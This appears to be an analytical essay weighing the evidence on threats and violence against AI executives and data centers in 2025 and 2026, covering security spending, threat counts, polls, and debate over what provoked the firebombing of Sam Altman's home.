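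Yu attributes much of the rise in the number of companies to Thompson's death, but the timing only partly supports him. Dunham's figures cover only the start and end of a four-year period, and Thompson was killed near the end of the third year, so they can't show how much of the rise came before his death. Still, it would be surprising if such a public killing had made no difference, and Yu has less financial interest in the subject than most people who comment on it, because Equilar sells pay data rather than security services.

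Equilar counted large companies in every industry. Il Post, which gives no source for its figures, reports that the share of leading technology companies paying for security started a little higher, at about 27 percent, and ended at almost the same level. If both sets of figures are right, the technology industry would stand out for how much a few of its companies pay, rather than for the share of companies that pay.

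Executives' attitudes seem to have changed along with their boards'. Sid Kosaraju, the president of the protection firm Crisis24, told Dunham that technology executives once treated security as a "necessary evil" or even frowned on it. Many founders liked to think of themselves as ordinary people, and having a bodyguard made that harder. Hamilton said that clients now agree to safe rooms and armored vehicles that advisers have recommended for 20 years. Both men profit from the change, but their accounts are consistent with Equilar's numbers.

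According to The Week's *AI*, a digest of press coverage, Moreno-Gama posted about "Luigi-ing tech CEOs" before prosecutors charged him with attempted murder. The word refers to Luigi Mangione, whom prosecutors charged with killing Thompson. If Moreno-Gama wrote the post, security advisers were right to worry that one killing could serve as a model for attacks in an unrelated industry. But the post would not show that he copied the method of Thompson's killing, and it could also have been a grim joke of a kind common online after Thompson's death.

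### Protection before and after April 2026

AI companies began hiring guards before the firebomb attack on Altman's home. Lin cites the Journal's report that Anthropic has had round-the-clock security since 2024. The board made its finding about the Amodeis in 2025, and the company spent the $4.1 million that same year. Altman, too, already had a security guard at his home on April 10.

Thompson's death may not explain the start of Anthropic's program either. Lin doesn't say in which month of 2024 the round-the-clock security began, but Thompson was killed less than four weeks before the end of that year, so it probably began before his death. A likelier cause is that the company and its founders were becoming well known, which is close to the reason the board gave a year later.

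Nobody outside Anthropic can tell how fast its spending on executive security has grown, because the company did not disclose its 2024 spending and a single year's figure cannot show a trend. It is also too early to tell whether spending jumped after the April attack. Pay tables cover completed years, so shareholders should see the 2026 costs in 2027.

In 2026, Anthropic began providing security for its chief financial officer, Krishna Rao, who is much less well known than the Amodeis. Dina does not report the cost or the month, so the decision may have come before or after the attack on Altman. Another plausible reason for the timing is that a chief financial officer becomes more prominent when a company prepares to sell shares.

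Reporters have named few other executives who increased their protection. An anonymous technology founder told Rosenberg, in The Information, that he had noticed more security at industry events around Ali Ghodsi, who runs the data company Databricks, and Tobi Lütke, who runs the online shopping company Shopify. Neither company would comment. One person's impression is thin evidence, and it does not establish when either man added guards. Seeing other people's guards had unsettled the founder, and he had begun to wonder whether he should get more protection too, which is a small example of the imitation that Yu describes.

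Accounts from protection firms point more clearly to an increase. Rory Moran, who oversees executive security at United Security, Inc., told Dawn that the firm had seen "a clear uptick" in recent months, which he linked to how often the large AI and technology companies are in the news. Moran is well placed to know about his own firm's orders, though he also has a commercial reason to say that business is good. His account describes demand, which can rise because executives are more frightened, whether or not they are in more danger.

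OpenAI has not published what it spends on protecting its executives. Il Post reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies are spending millions of dollars on protection, some of it for executives and managers below the chief executive who have important roles in developing AI, but it gave no figure for any one company. Given the attack on Altman and his prominence, OpenAI probably spends at least as much on him as Anthropic spent on Dario Amodei in 2025, but that is a guess.

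Besides hiring guards, executives can try to be less visible or less disliked, if the danger depends on those things. The founder who spoke to Rosenberg asked for anonymity because he feared that being named would draw attention to him. Keeping a low profile is harder for the head of a company that needs customers, investors and the goodwill of governments. Dario Amodei, for example, went on publishing essays under his own name after the company learned of the August threat against him.

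Executives can change their message more easily than they can withdraw from public view. Fear of violence may be partly why they are rethinking how they talk about their products, as Ellis and colleagues suggested. But a company with falling public support, local fights over its data centers and shares to sell would want to sound more reassuring even if nobody had threatened its staff, and no executive has publicly said that safety was the deciding factor.

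## Whether violence against AI companies is rising

Guards and home security are easier to justify if the danger is growing. Many people in the industry think it is. Their most striking evidence is Liferaft's count of digital threats against AI executives and data centers, which rose sevenfold between late February and May 2026. Sceptics answer that a few acts by unconnected people do not establish a trend, and that the most alarming figures come from firms that profit from fear.

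The two sides are partly discussing different things. Liferaft counted messages, which can increase without a rise in attacks. The sceptics' point that the attackers were unconnected is about organization rather than frequency. Attacks by people who have never met can still become more frequent if the same events anger them all.

### Liferaft's count

Lin quotes Liferaft's chief executive, Jonathan Graff, who told the Journal that he was surprised by "how bad it's gotten over such a short period of time". Il Post reports that threats rose faster than the firm had expected from earlier trends. Neither article gives the initial number of threats or Liferaft's criteria for counting them, and the firm does not appear to have published a report supporting the figure.

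In a February press release, Liferaft (2026) wrote that its software continuously gathers data from social media and from the deep and dark web, which ordinary search engines do not reach. Customers set up the searches they need. The sevenfold figure may come from those searches, though this is only a guess. If so, it would rise whenever more AI companies became customers or existing customers searched for more names. Security departments had reason to do both after the attack on Sam Altman's home in April.

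Even if the sevenfold figure is accurate, the rise could be trivial or serious, depending on the starting number. The numbers below are invented, based on the assumption that one threat in 10,000 leads to an attack.

| Invented example | Small base | Large base |
|---|---|---|
| Threats in late February | 10 | 1,000 |
| Threats in May | 70 | 7,000 |
| Additional threats | 60 | 6,000 |
| Additional attacks to expect | 0.006 | 0.6 |

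With the small base, one obsessive person who posted 60 messages could account for the whole increase. With the large base, the increase would probably mean that many more people were making threats, and a security chief would have good reason to expect trouble. The calculation also assumes that the new threats are as serious as the old ones. If most of the new ones are jokes, the increase in danger is smaller in both cases.

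The April attack may have inflated the count. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that Liferaft found 100 threats in a week of February and 700 in a week of May, and that 450 of the 700 were jokes about the firebombing, praise for it or calls for someone to repeat it. Other threats would then have risen from 100 to 250. Some of the 450 would still deserve attention, because a person who calls for a second attack may mean it. But a single event would have caused most of the rise, and the number might fall again as people lost interest.

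The sceptics' complaint about profit has become stronger this year. On March 18, a few weeks into the count period, Liferaft (2026) announced that Securitas, a security company with about 322,000 employees, had completed its purchase of the firm. Liferaft's owner now sells physical protection as well as monitoring. The figure could still be right, but it is now more important to know whether anyone else has found the same rise.

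### An independent look at online threats

The closest thing to an independent check is *A Year of Monitoring* (2026), in which The Soufan Center, a nonprofit research group, summarizes posts about data centers from July 2025 to July 2026. The researchers collected the posts mainly from X and Reddit, partly with software and partly by hand. They found hundreds of posts and comments with threatening language, from harassment to direct threats of violence, but these were only a small fraction of the discussion.

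Hundreds of posts a year works out to between eight and about 80 a month. At that volume, one burst of anger could multiply a monthly total several times over, and The Soufan Center did find that threats came in short bursts and then died away. Liferaft's base may be much larger, since it searches more of the internet and also counts threats against AI executives. Still, because threats can come in bursts, a difference between two months is weak evidence of a trend.

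Most of the direct threats of violence were against infrastructure. Only a small minority of posts threatened council members, planning commissions or the companies building data centers. Liferaft counted executives and data centers together. If its posts resemble those the researchers collected, most of the sevenfold rise could concern buildings, and the rise would be a poor measure of the danger an executive faces at home.

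Many of the posts were also vague. People wrote of "arson" or "fire" against "a data center" or "everyone involved" rather than a particular place or person. Others used "luigi-ed" to mean killed, mostly in ways the researchers did not find credible. A simple word search would count many of these posts as threats but miss real ones, because some users misspell words such as "bomb" or use memes and emojis to get past moderators. It is unclear whether such a search would overcount or undercount threats overall.

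Researchers at The Soufan Center broadly agree with Liferaft that threats are rising, so the claim doesn't rest only on a company with something to sell. In November 2025, The Soufan Center (2025) reported that online threats to sabotage data centers had proliferated over the previous year, so the rise probably began well before the attack on Altman's home. The Soufan Center's *Violent Threats and Data Center Resistance Accelerate* (2026), published on May 5, describes a "small but growing number" of violent comments and more direct threats against people blamed for the spread of AI.

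The size of the increase in threats is much less certain, because the researchers did not publish monthly counts. They did find that overall discussion of data centers surged in April 2026 and stayed higher afterwards. If threats grew only as fast as the discussion, there would be more of them even if the opposition had not become more violent in tone. The total matters to a security chief because any threat could be carried out. The share of posts that are threats is a better measure of whether opponents of AI are becoming more extreme, and nothing published so far shows that it has risen.

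### Attacks and official warnings

Attacks are more direct evidence of danger than posts, but there have been too few to establish a trend. The Journal's reporters found only one serious attempt to harm an AI executive. Suppose that such attacks happen independently, at a steady average of one every two years, a rate invented for this example. The chance of at least one in any given year would be about 39 percent. Even if the danger stayed the same, there would be about a 24 percent chance of a quiet 2025 followed by an attack in 2026.

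The same arithmetic also weakens the sceptics' case. If the average had quadrupled to two attacks a year, about 41 percent of years would still have no more than one. The firebombing is therefore consistent with both a steady danger and a fourfold increase, and anyone confident of either must be relying on something other than this attack.

A broader definition brings in more cases. Four days before the firebombing, someone fired 13 bullets into an Indianapolis councillor's home and left a note against data centers. The Soufan Center lists three later incidents as signs of escalation:

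- In May, a township treasurer in Michigan resigned, citing death threats, during a dispute over a data center.
- In June, the authorities disrupted an alleged plot to kill officials at a White House event, in which data centers' use of water was one of several grievances.
- In July, Extinction Rebellion activists in the Netherlands threw balloons filled with chemicals at a Microsoft data center.

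These cases are the best evidence for a real increase in violence and intimidation, because they don't depend on how anyone counts posts. But they differ widely in seriousness and motive, and none of the three was aimed at an AI executive. The list also has no comparable count for earlier years. After April, journalists and researchers were looking for such incidents, and may have noticed some they would have overlooked a year earlier.

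Five of the seven incidents on record in San Francisco between April and August 2026 happened in April. The danger may have peaked that month, or companies may have been quicker to call the police in the weeks after the firebombing.

The shooting in Indianapolis and the attack on Altman's home happened close together, but the dates make it unlikely that one inspired the other. Moreno-Gama had reached his San Francisco hotel by April 6, the day of the shooting, and prosecutors say he had been preparing for weeks. The Counter Extremism Project's *Anti-Tech Extremism and the Data Center Challenge* argues that two incidents do not by themselves establish a unified movement, and the timing supports this. The group, a nonprofit that studies extremism, nevertheless warns that counterterrorism agencies, which are used to looking for organizations and clear ideologies, could easily miss an angry resident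 or a worker who has lost a job.

A consistent count of AI companies' police reports over several years would be better evidence than any of this. National crime statistics are a poor substitute because the FBI groups offenses by type, such as arson or assault, not by whether the victim works in AI.

Government agencies have written a good deal about the subject, mostly warnings. According to Gizmodo's *The Feds and Law Enforcement Are Worried AI Backlash Could Turn Into*, WIRED obtained more than 1,000 pages of unpublished reports on "anti-technology extremists" and related concerns from the Department of Homeland Security, the FBI and fusion centers (offices where federal, state and local agencies share intelligence). In one assessment, quoted in Computing's *US agencies cite 'anti-tech extremism' amid AI backlash*, New York City's Intelligence and Counterterrorism Bureau wrote that advances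 in AI over the next five years could contribute to large protests and "anti-tech violent extremist activity".

In late 2025, before the April attacks, police officials in Philadelphia wrote in a bulletin that domestic violent extremists were "likely interested in targeting" data centers with physical or cyber attacks, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. Sledge and Biddle (2026) obtained a copy for The Intercept and made it public in *Philly Cops Admit That They're Tracking "First Amendment Activity" Critical of AI*.

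These documents are better evidence of official concern than of a rise in violence. A prediction that something could happen within five years is hard to prove wrong. Intelligence officers also have a reason to warn too often, since the public will blame them for an attack they missed but will rarely hear about a false alarm. Some may know of plots they cannot disclose, but outsiders cannot judge how likely that is.

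### Polls on whether violence is acceptable

An attacker who expects admiration may be more willing to act, so it would be useful to know how many people condone violence against AI leaders. Most available polls are about political violence in general.

The closest survey question to one about an AI leader was about Elon Musk. The Network Contagion Research Institute, which studies how extreme ideas spread online, surveyed 1,264 US residents, with the sample balanced to match the census on race, gender, age and education. According to Gript, an Irish news site, 31 percent thought murdering Musk would be at least somewhat justified, and 38 percent thought the same of President Trump. Musk owns an AI company, but the subtitle of the institute's report refers to burning Teslas, and many respondents were probably thinking of his cars and his politics. The result is therefore weak evidence about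 attitudes to someone like Altman or Dario Amodei.

Other surveys found much less support for violence. In Verasight's *Views on political violence* (2026), a poll of 504 adults with a margin of error of 4.6 points, 86 percent said it was unacceptable to assault someone for a political cause they agreed with, and about 7 percent said it was acceptable. For *Political Violence and Free Speech* (2026), YouGov surveyed 1,115 adult citizens in late April, less than three weeks after the firebombing. Five percent thought it was sometimes justified for politicians to call for violence against their enemies, and 84 percent said it never was.

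Young people seem more tolerant of violence. In the *Fall 2025 Harvard Youth Poll*, run by the Institute of Politics at Harvard Kennedy School, 39 percent of young Americans accepted it in at least one circumstance. The circumstance they accepted most often, at 28 percent, was a government violating individual rights. But counting everyone who accepts violence in any of several circumstances will produce a high total, and a person who would resist a tyrannical government might be horrified by the firebombing of a chief executive's house.

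Differences in wording probably explain much of the spread between these results. Gallup notes that far fewer people approve of political violence when a question specifies assault or murder, and that general questions may overstate support, partly because many respondents are not thinking of the most extreme acts. The Musk result does not fit that pattern, since the question was about murder. One possible reason is that "at least somewhat justified" includes people with only slight sympathy for the idea.

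None of these polls can show whether approval of violence against AI leaders is growing, because none asked the same question about them at two different times. After the attack on Altman's home, The Soufan Center found a "limited but notable" number of online messages supporting the attacker, far fewer than after the killing of Brian Thompson. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because Thompson died and nobody was hurt at Altman's home, so the April attack was a smaller story. Still, there doesn't seem to have been a large public ready to celebrate violence against the industry.

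### Lawful opposition to data centers

Opposition to data centers is growing quickly, and in the first quarter of 2026 it was on the same scale as in all of 2025. Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* (2026) counts at least 75 projects, worth about $130 billion, that local opposition blocked or delayed in that quarter. The number of active opposition groups rose from 396 at the end of 2025 to 833 at the end of March, in 49 states, according to Fortune (2026).

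Data Center Watch is part of a consulting firm that helps clients judge the political risks to their projects. Those clients are mainly concerned that a council will refuse a permit or a legislature will pass a ban. In July, for example, New York became the first state to impose a moratorium on the largest data centers, and voters in Monterey Park, California, permanently banned them from their city. Such decisions can cost a developer a great deal of money without anyone being in physical danger.

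The rise in the number of groups may also overstate the growth in the number of opponents. Data Center Watch (2026) notes that statewide organizations and national advocacy groups have joined the local ones, so the count could include environmental groups that have existed for decades but only recently took a position on data centers. The firm may also have become better at finding groups, and like Liferaft, it sells its services to companies worried about the activity it counts.

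Polls suggest that opposition to AI rarely leads to violence. Jones (2026), in *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area*, reported a Gallup survey in which seven in ten Americans opposed having an AI data center built in their area. The 48 percent who were strongly opposed represent more than 120 million adults, yet there have been only a handful of known attacks. Abrams (2026), in *To Mitigate Anti-Tech Violence, Strengthen Democracy*, makes the same point about Indianapolis, where many of the councillor's constituents spoke out against the data center he had backed and only one turned to violence.

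Opposition to data centers can grow while views of AI stay the same. The Annenberg Public Policy Center found that the share of Americans opposed to new data centers in their area rose from 49 to 61 percent in four months. Over roughly the same period, the share who expected AI to have a negative effect on the country over the next decade stayed at 39 percent. If anger at AI itself endangers executives, the growth of local campaigns against data centers is a poor measure of that danger.

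A larger opposition may still raise the risk of violence, because it probably includes more people capable of it, and a bitter local dispute gives them a target. But opponents who can stop a project by winning a vote have less reason to turn to violence. It is unclear which effect is stronger, so the doubling in the number of groups is not by itself a reason to change an estimate of the danger.

### Planning for the worst plausible case

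Companies can accept most of these doubts and still defend their spending by arguing that protection has to suit the worst plausible case rather than the average one. In an average year nobody attacks a given executive, but a single successful attack can kill. On this view, a company can hire guards without proof that attacks are becoming more common, just as it installs sprinklers without proof that fires are.

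A lack of warning signs is only weak evidence that executives are safe. If PauseAI's account is right, Moreno-Gama never explicitly called for violence in the group's online forum, so a search for threats there would have found little. Security staff who see no increase in threatening posts could still face an attacker who had posted none.

This is a good argument for having some protection, but it does not show that the danger has risen, since it would apply equally if the danger were constant. It also sets no upper limit on spending, because one can always imagine a worse attack, so much depends on what counts as "plausible". The Counter Extremism Project suggests that analysts look for a specific target, reconnaissance, capability and movement toward action. A post that calls for burning down "a data center" usually has none of these, while the allegations against Moreno-Gama include at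 least three: the list of names and addresses, the weapons and the journey from Texas.

Protecting executives may also move the danger elsewhere. The Counter Extremism Project warns that attackers may turn to easier targets as prominent people become harder to reach. Local officials are the obvious candidates because their names are public and few have guards. The Soufan Center found some of the most threatening language in disputes over their decisions. A company that plans only for the worst that could happen to its own leaders will overlook these officials, who take on some of the risk when they approve its buildings.

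## What is blamed for the violence

Within days of the firebombing of Sam Altman's home, people were arguing about who had provoked it. Some in industry and government blamed those who warn that AI could kill everyone. Others blamed AI executives, who have often given the same warning and have also predicted mass unemployment. Daniel Moreno-Gama's lawyers pointed to his mental health, and several lesser-known threats seem to have come from private disputes. These causes can act together, so people mostly disagree about how much each contributed.

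### Warnings of extinction

Two days after the attack, Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI and a technology investor, wrote that "doomers" should take a serious look at "what they have helped incite". "Doomer" is a mostly hostile name for someone who thinks advanced AI will probably end in catastrophe. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Attempted firebombing has tech titans worried about AI backlash* (2026) quoted him alongside Jenkins, the district attorney. She asked the country to reflect on "often incendiary rhetoric" about AI but did not say whose rhetoric she meant.

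Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, said that some of the conversation was "not necessarily responsible" and that such ideas "do have consequences". Duffy reports in *The attack on Sam Altman exposed a dark underbelly* that Jason Wolfe, who works on alignment at OpenAI (making AI systems act on human values), objected, writing that it was bad for public debate to treat all critics of AI as doomers. Wolfe later posted that he had read Lehane's full remarks and had a higher opinion of them, because Lehane had also accepted that people had legitimate reasons to ask questions.

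*Pause AI and Stop AI* (Goldman, 2026) quotes Nirit Weiss-Blatt, an independent researcher who writes the newsletter AI Panic, as saying that apocalyptic talk can radicalize "young, anxious followers, looking for purpose" even if nobody calls for violence. Someone who believes a few companies are about to kill everyone may come to see killing their executives as self-defense, without any encouragement. The website Garry's List argues that newspapers and politicians made this belief respectable by treating it as a serious policy position, so that Moreno-Gama "was handed" his worldview rather than inventing it.

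Research on extremism gives this view some support. Jordyn Abrams, a fellow at George Washington University's Program on Extremism, argues in *Less Apocalyptic Rhetoric Can Help Mitigate Anti-Tech Violence* (2026) that people who expect the end of the world tolerate more risk and may feel that ordinary moral rules no longer apply. Her examples include the Islamic State and Theodore Kaczynski, the "Unabomber", who justified nearly 20 years of bombings by the disaster he thought industrial society would bring. She also cites the Zizians, a cult-like group linked to six deaths, whose leader came to see AI as a threat to humanity. That example is weaker because the killings attributed to the group do not appear to have been aimed at people who build AI.

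A case from November 2025 fits the argument better. Goldman reports that callers told police that a co-founder of Stop AI, a group that wants to end the development of advanced AI, had threatened to go to OpenAI's offices and "murder people". He had allegedly assaulted another of the group's leaders during a dispute in which he reportedly suggested giving up nonviolence. Techdirt's *Radicalized Anti-AI Activist Should Be A Wake Up Call For Doomer Rhetoric* describes earlier statements in which he treated almost anything he did as justifiable because he believed OpenAI was going to "kill everyone and every living thing on earth". He then disappeared, and was still missing in April 2026. If these accounts are accurate, he had concluded that violence was permissible because AI threatened extinction, which is much the same reasoning that Weiss-Blatt describes.

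Almost nobody who holds apocalyptic beliefs hurts anyone. Abrams cites a 2022 poll in which nearly 40 percent of Americans, or roughly 100 million adults, said they were living in the end times. Apocalyptic belief is therefore not enough to cause violence, but it could still make an attack more likely. If it raised the chance that a person would attack someone from one in 100 million to five in 100 million, it would be harmless in nearly everyone who held it and could still be the reason for most of the attacks.

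### Altman's post

Altman first pointed to journalism about himself. In a blog post on the day of the attack, he mentioned an "incendiary" article, a long New Yorker investigation published a few days earlier. It described how many people who had worked with him distrusted him. Someone had told him that the article made things more dangerous for him. He wrote that he had brushed this aside but now thought he had "underestimated the power of words and narratives" (Business Today, 2026). The Verge reported that he later regretted the word "incendiary".

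The article is unlikely to have caused the attack. Prosecutors say Moreno-Gama prepared for weeks, which means he had started before it came out, and the published extracts from his alleged writings are about extinction, not Altman's honesty. The article could still have affected his choice of target or timing, but no evidence of that has been published.

Altman also wrote that "fear and anxiety about AI is justified" and asked everyone to "de-escalate the rhetoric and tactics", which made his post less one-sided than Krishnan's. According to Lozano and Oyekanmi, he included a family photograph in the hope that it might dissuade the next attacker.

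### The suspect's contact with campaign groups

PauseAI and Stop AI are separate organizations, though people often confuse them. PauseAI began in the Netherlands in 2023 and limits itself to lawful protest and lobbying. Holly Elmore, who leads its independent American counterpart, PauseAI US, told Goldman that she had expelled Stop AI's two founders because they wanted to break the law through civil disobedience. Stop AI says it also removed both men, in 2025, and that its current leaders are committed to nonviolence.

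Moreno-Gama had some contact with both groups but belonged to neither. PauseAI's *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026) says that he took part in no campaigns, attended no events and received no support. PauseAI's moderators warned him about the one message they found ambiguous. After the attack they banned him and began deleting his messages, which the group describes as routine for a ban, but stopped when they realized investigators might need them. Goldman's article quotes one message, from December 3, 2025: "We are close to midnight, it's time to actually act." Many campaigners would write the same about a petition, and it looks sinister only in light of what he allegedly did four months later.

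Stop AI says he joined its public forum, introduced himself and asked, "Will speaking about violence get me banned?" Someone gave him a firm yes, and he stopped posting. Stop AI dates this to several months before the attack and Duffy to earlier in 2026, so it probably happened in the first weeks of the year. He made his remark about "Luigi-ing tech CEOs" in an online exchange with the hosts of an AI podcast. He seems to have been thinking about violence well before April and looking for somewhere to discuss it.

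None of this settles whether the groups influenced Moreno-Gama. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who thinks AI may well kill everyone, notes in *Political Violence Is Never Acceptable* that PauseAI's rhetoric may have shaped Moreno-Gama, or that he may have been drawn to the group because he already held such views. He posted 34 messages in two years on a chat server, about one every three weeks, which suggests that he was at most a marginal member of the community, though he could have read far more than he wrote.

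PauseAI argues that groups like it make violence less likely. It says frightened people look for something to do and, without a peaceful movement, would act alone with nobody urging restraint. Valerie Sizemore, one of Stop AI's leaders, made the same argument to Goldman. This is plausible, but Moreno-Gama's case is a poor test of it, because he never became involved enough for other members to know him. Stop AI was right to refuse talk of violence when it answered his question, but the refusal also ended its contact with someone who may have needed watching or help.

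### Executives' own predictions

Critics of the industry object to hearing the call for calm from AI executives. In 2015 Altman wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was probably "the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". In 2023 he, Dario Amodei and Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, signed a public statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Platformer's *Sam Altman's second thoughts* cites these statements and concludes that the people building AI helped create the public's hostility by describing the technology as imminent and dangerous. The columnist, whose fiancé works at Anthropic, says that none of this means Altman deserved to be attacked.

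Executives have been as blunt about jobs. Amodei warned in 2025 that AI could wipe out half of entry-level white-collar jobs, and Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, predicted that it would automate most white-collar tasks within 18 months. Angelo (2026) suggests in *OpenAI policy chief says AI companies 'need to do a much better job'* that such statements may both help justify the companies' high valuations and feed the backlash. Gizmodo's *The AI Doomers Who Are Playing With Fire* goes further and calls the warnings as much a sales tactic as a sincere forecast. It argues that the executives "were the doomers", at least when it was convenient, because a product powerful enough to end the world or replace a workforce impresses investors and corporate customers.

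The criticism of executives goes beyond hypocrisy. A warning about AI is more frightening when it comes from someone building it, who presumably knows more than a protester and has a reason to play down the danger. Executives also reach far more people than PauseAI does. Someone who had never heard of the campaign groups could have learned from a chief executive's testimony to Congress that AI might go badly wrong.

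Platformer argues that people who believe they can restrain the companies through votes and laws are less likely to turn to violence. Altman has called for democratic control of AI, yet OpenAI lobbied against a California safety bill that the governor later vetoed, worked to weaken the European Union's AI Act, and backed an Illinois bill that would limit its liability for serious harm. If citizens conclude that the companies have blocked lawful ways to restrain them, a few may turn to violence. This is a reasonable worry about the long run, but it explains less about the violence in April, because no published extract from Moreno-Gama's alleged writings mentions a defeated bill.

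By mid-2026 the companies were sounding more cheerful. Il Post reported in a June headline that AI companies now wanted to reassure the public that everything would be fine. The change had begun earlier at OpenAI, where Lehane said in April that the industry needed to explain why AI would be good for people and their families. Platformer reported that the company's chief revenue officer told staff that same month that Anthropic had built its story on "fear" and that OpenAI's positive message would win. Anthropic did not consistently adopt the more cheerful tone. In July, Abrams cited a recent Anthropic blog post that called for slower AI development worldwide so that people would not lose control of AI systems.

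Reassurance is unlikely to reduce the anger much. Wilkins (2026), in *Clueless AI CEOs Still Baffled Why Everybody's So Mad About AI*, mocked the belief that cheerful messaging could end the public's dislike of AI. Workers who expect to lose their jobs have reason to be angry whatever tone a chief executive takes. If executives still privately expect upheaval, reassuring people would be dishonest and would probably make them angrier once they found out. Wolfe instead proposed being honest about the risks and earning trust by delivering real benefits.

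### The reply from those who warn of extinction

Every prominent group that campaigns on extinction risk condemned the attack. Anthony Aguirre, who leads the nonprofit Future of Life Institute (FLI), PauseAI's largest single funder, called it "despicable and utterly indefensible" the same day in *FLI CEO's statement on the attack against Sam Altman's home* (2026). PauseAI wrote that everyone, including Altman, deserves to be safe, and that using the attack against peaceful campaigners was opportunistic.

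The fullest reply came from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has warned for two decades that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, would probably kill everyone. Weiss-Blatt had said he was one of the people who drive others to extremes by insisting that extinction is imminent. *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* (Yudkowsky, 2026) answers that how a violent person reacts to the danger has no bearing on whether it is real. He says some of his critics reason that belief in extinction must be false because it could be used to justify violence, which is a fallacy.

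His case that violence would fail has several steps:

- A ban on superintelligence has to hold everywhere, since a system built in any country could kill people in all of them.
- No single person is essential. If Hassabis tried to shut down Google DeepMind, Yudkowsky writes, Google would replace him, and if one company collapsed, others would buy its chips.
- Partial success is worth little. Closing one coal plant reduces pollution a little, but stopping 5 percent of AI research would not save 5 percent of the lives at stake. It would only delay the same outcome slightly.
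- Violence costs a movement the sympathy of the public and of politicians, whom it needs in order to get a treaty.

So even someone who was certain of extinction and had no moral scruples would have no reason to attack an executive. Yudkowsky compares such an attack to killing puppies to cure a child's cancer, which would not work however certain the parent was of the diagnosis.

Some of his readers were not fully convinced. One commented that the puppies are a poor comparison because Altman, unlike them, has some influence on what the attacker fears. Another suggested that an attacker may hope to make running an AI company so unpleasant that people no longer want to do it. The second objection is stronger because it does not depend on Altman being irreplaceable, and the document attributed to Moreno-Gama did urge others to kill as well. Yudkowsky's first step still answers most of this objection,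 because frightening executives in San Francisco would not stop laboratories in other countries.

His fourth step is more open to dispute. Doug McAdam, a Stanford sociologist who studies social movements, told Duffy that radical outbursts have sometimes made a movement's moderates more credible, and that the movement against AI was gaining "visibility and leverage" even as people condemned its fringe. Another commenter on Yudkowsky's essay, who had reviewed the research on protests, was 80 percent confident that violent protests do not work but only 40 percent confident that they backfire. Campaigners would therefore do better to argue that violence is wrong than that it is useless, though most argue both. Mowshowitz writes that violence would be immoral even if it were effective, and that people dwell on the practical point because it is less obvious.

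Critics have also treated as incitement Yudkowsky's 2023 statement in Time magazine that governments should be willing to destroy a rogue data center by airstrike. He replies that a state enforcing a treaty uses force that people can predict and avoid, unlike someone throwing a firebomb at night. The distinction is sound, and nearly everyone accepts it for other laws. But a troubled reader might remember the proposed airstrike without remembering that it was meant to enforce a treaty.

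Some of the encouragement to violence comes from supporters of rapid AI development. Yudkowsky and Mowshowitz both reproduce posts in which such supporters taunt campaigners for not attacking anyone, arguing that anyone who truly believed AI would lead to extinction would do so. Yudkowsky advises young campaigners to ignore the taunts, since opponents would not goad them into something that would help the campaign. It is unclear whether Moreno-Gama ever saw such posts.

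The argument about truth is correct, but it does not answer all of the critics' points. Abrams accepts that companies must be open about the risks and asks only that they describe them soberly. Agustín Covarrubias, a co-director of Kairos, a nonprofit that encourages people to work on risks from advanced AI, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that it was wrong to blame the AI safety community, but that people can misread arguments about such high stakes as a justification for extreme action. Mowshowitz wants campaigners to stop calling AI developers "murderers" or "evil" and to stop saying that the companies brought violence on themselves. He would keep the plain statement that superintelligence may kill everyone. This seems sensible, because calling someone a murderer implies that they deserve punishment, which a forecast of danger does not, and a campaign loses little by dropping the word.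 It would not satisfy critics who object to the forecast itself, which campaigners cannot give up if they believe it.

### Personal crisis and private grievance

Moreno-Gama's lawyers say he was in an acute mental health crisis, and his parents said his problems had begun only recently. If they are right, public argument about AI may have given him a focus without making him violent. But Matt Cobo, who then ran the FBI's San Francisco office, called the attack "planned, targeted and extremely serious", according to Fox News' *Suspect in Sam Altman Molotov cocktail plot cries meltdown, not attempted murder* (2026).

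Research on lone actors suggests that both descriptions can be true of the same attacker. *Bombing Alone* (Gill, Horgan and Deckert, 2014) studied 119 lone-actor terrorists in the United States and Europe and found that just under a third had a history of mental illness or personality disorder. Those who did also had a cause. *A False Dichotomy?* (Corner and Gill, 2015) compared lone actors with members of terrorist groups and found that the odds of mental illness were about 13 times higher among the lone actors. One likely reason is that groups turn away recruits who seem unstable. Lone actors often have personal troubles, a grievance and an ideology together, and the ideology gives them a target and a justification.

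In about 64 percent of the cases in *Bombing Alone*, the attacker had told family or friends that he intended to do something violent. Moreno-Gama's alleged remarks to the podcast hosts and his question to Stop AI resemble this pattern, although he didn't present either as a plan.

He joined PauseAI's server in about April 2024, wrote in December 2025 that it was time to act, asked Stop AI about violence around the start of 2026, and began seeing a psychiatrist in February. His fear of AI therefore began long before any publicly known treatment. An illness may have turned an old belief into a plan, or dread of extinction may have made him ill. He may also have been unwell for longer than his family realized. The dates fit all three explanations, and in the first two, belief and illness both contributed.

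Private grievances explain other cases much better. The Anthropic customer who wanted a refund and the job applicant who complained of stolen work each had a dispute with one company, and no one has reported that either mentioned extinction. Changing how people talk about AI risk would probably not have stopped them.

Another, broader cause has little to do with AI. Robert Pape, a political scientist at the University of Chicago, has found that a growing number of Americans tolerate violence against officials or corporations in support of their beliefs. To Mowshowitz, the Instagram users who cheered the firebombing seemed to be ordinary members of the public with no interest in extinction risk. Their comments reminded him of the reaction to the killing of Brian Thompson, which was also unrelated to that risk.

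### Testing the explanations against the cases

The table lists each explanation alongside the cases in which someone has reported a grievance. It leaves out the April 15 visit to Anthropic's lobby and the August messages about Dario Amodei, for which no grievance is known.

| Case | Reported grievance | Warnings of extinction | Executives' predictions | Crisis or private dispute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
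| Threat to OpenAI's offices, November 2025 | Extinction | Good fit | Possible | Possible; it followed a quarrel within Stop AI |
| Shooting at an Indianapolis councillor's home, April 2026 | A data center | Poor fit | Weak fit | Unknown; police had named no suspect or motive by mid-April |
| Firebombing of Altman's home, April 2026 | Extinction | Good fit | Possible | Good fit, if the defense is right |
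| Threat to Anthropic employees' children, April 2026 | Theft of work | Poor fit | Poor fit | Good fit |
| Threat to bring a pistol to Anthropic, June 2026 | A refund | Poor fit | Poor fit | Good fit |

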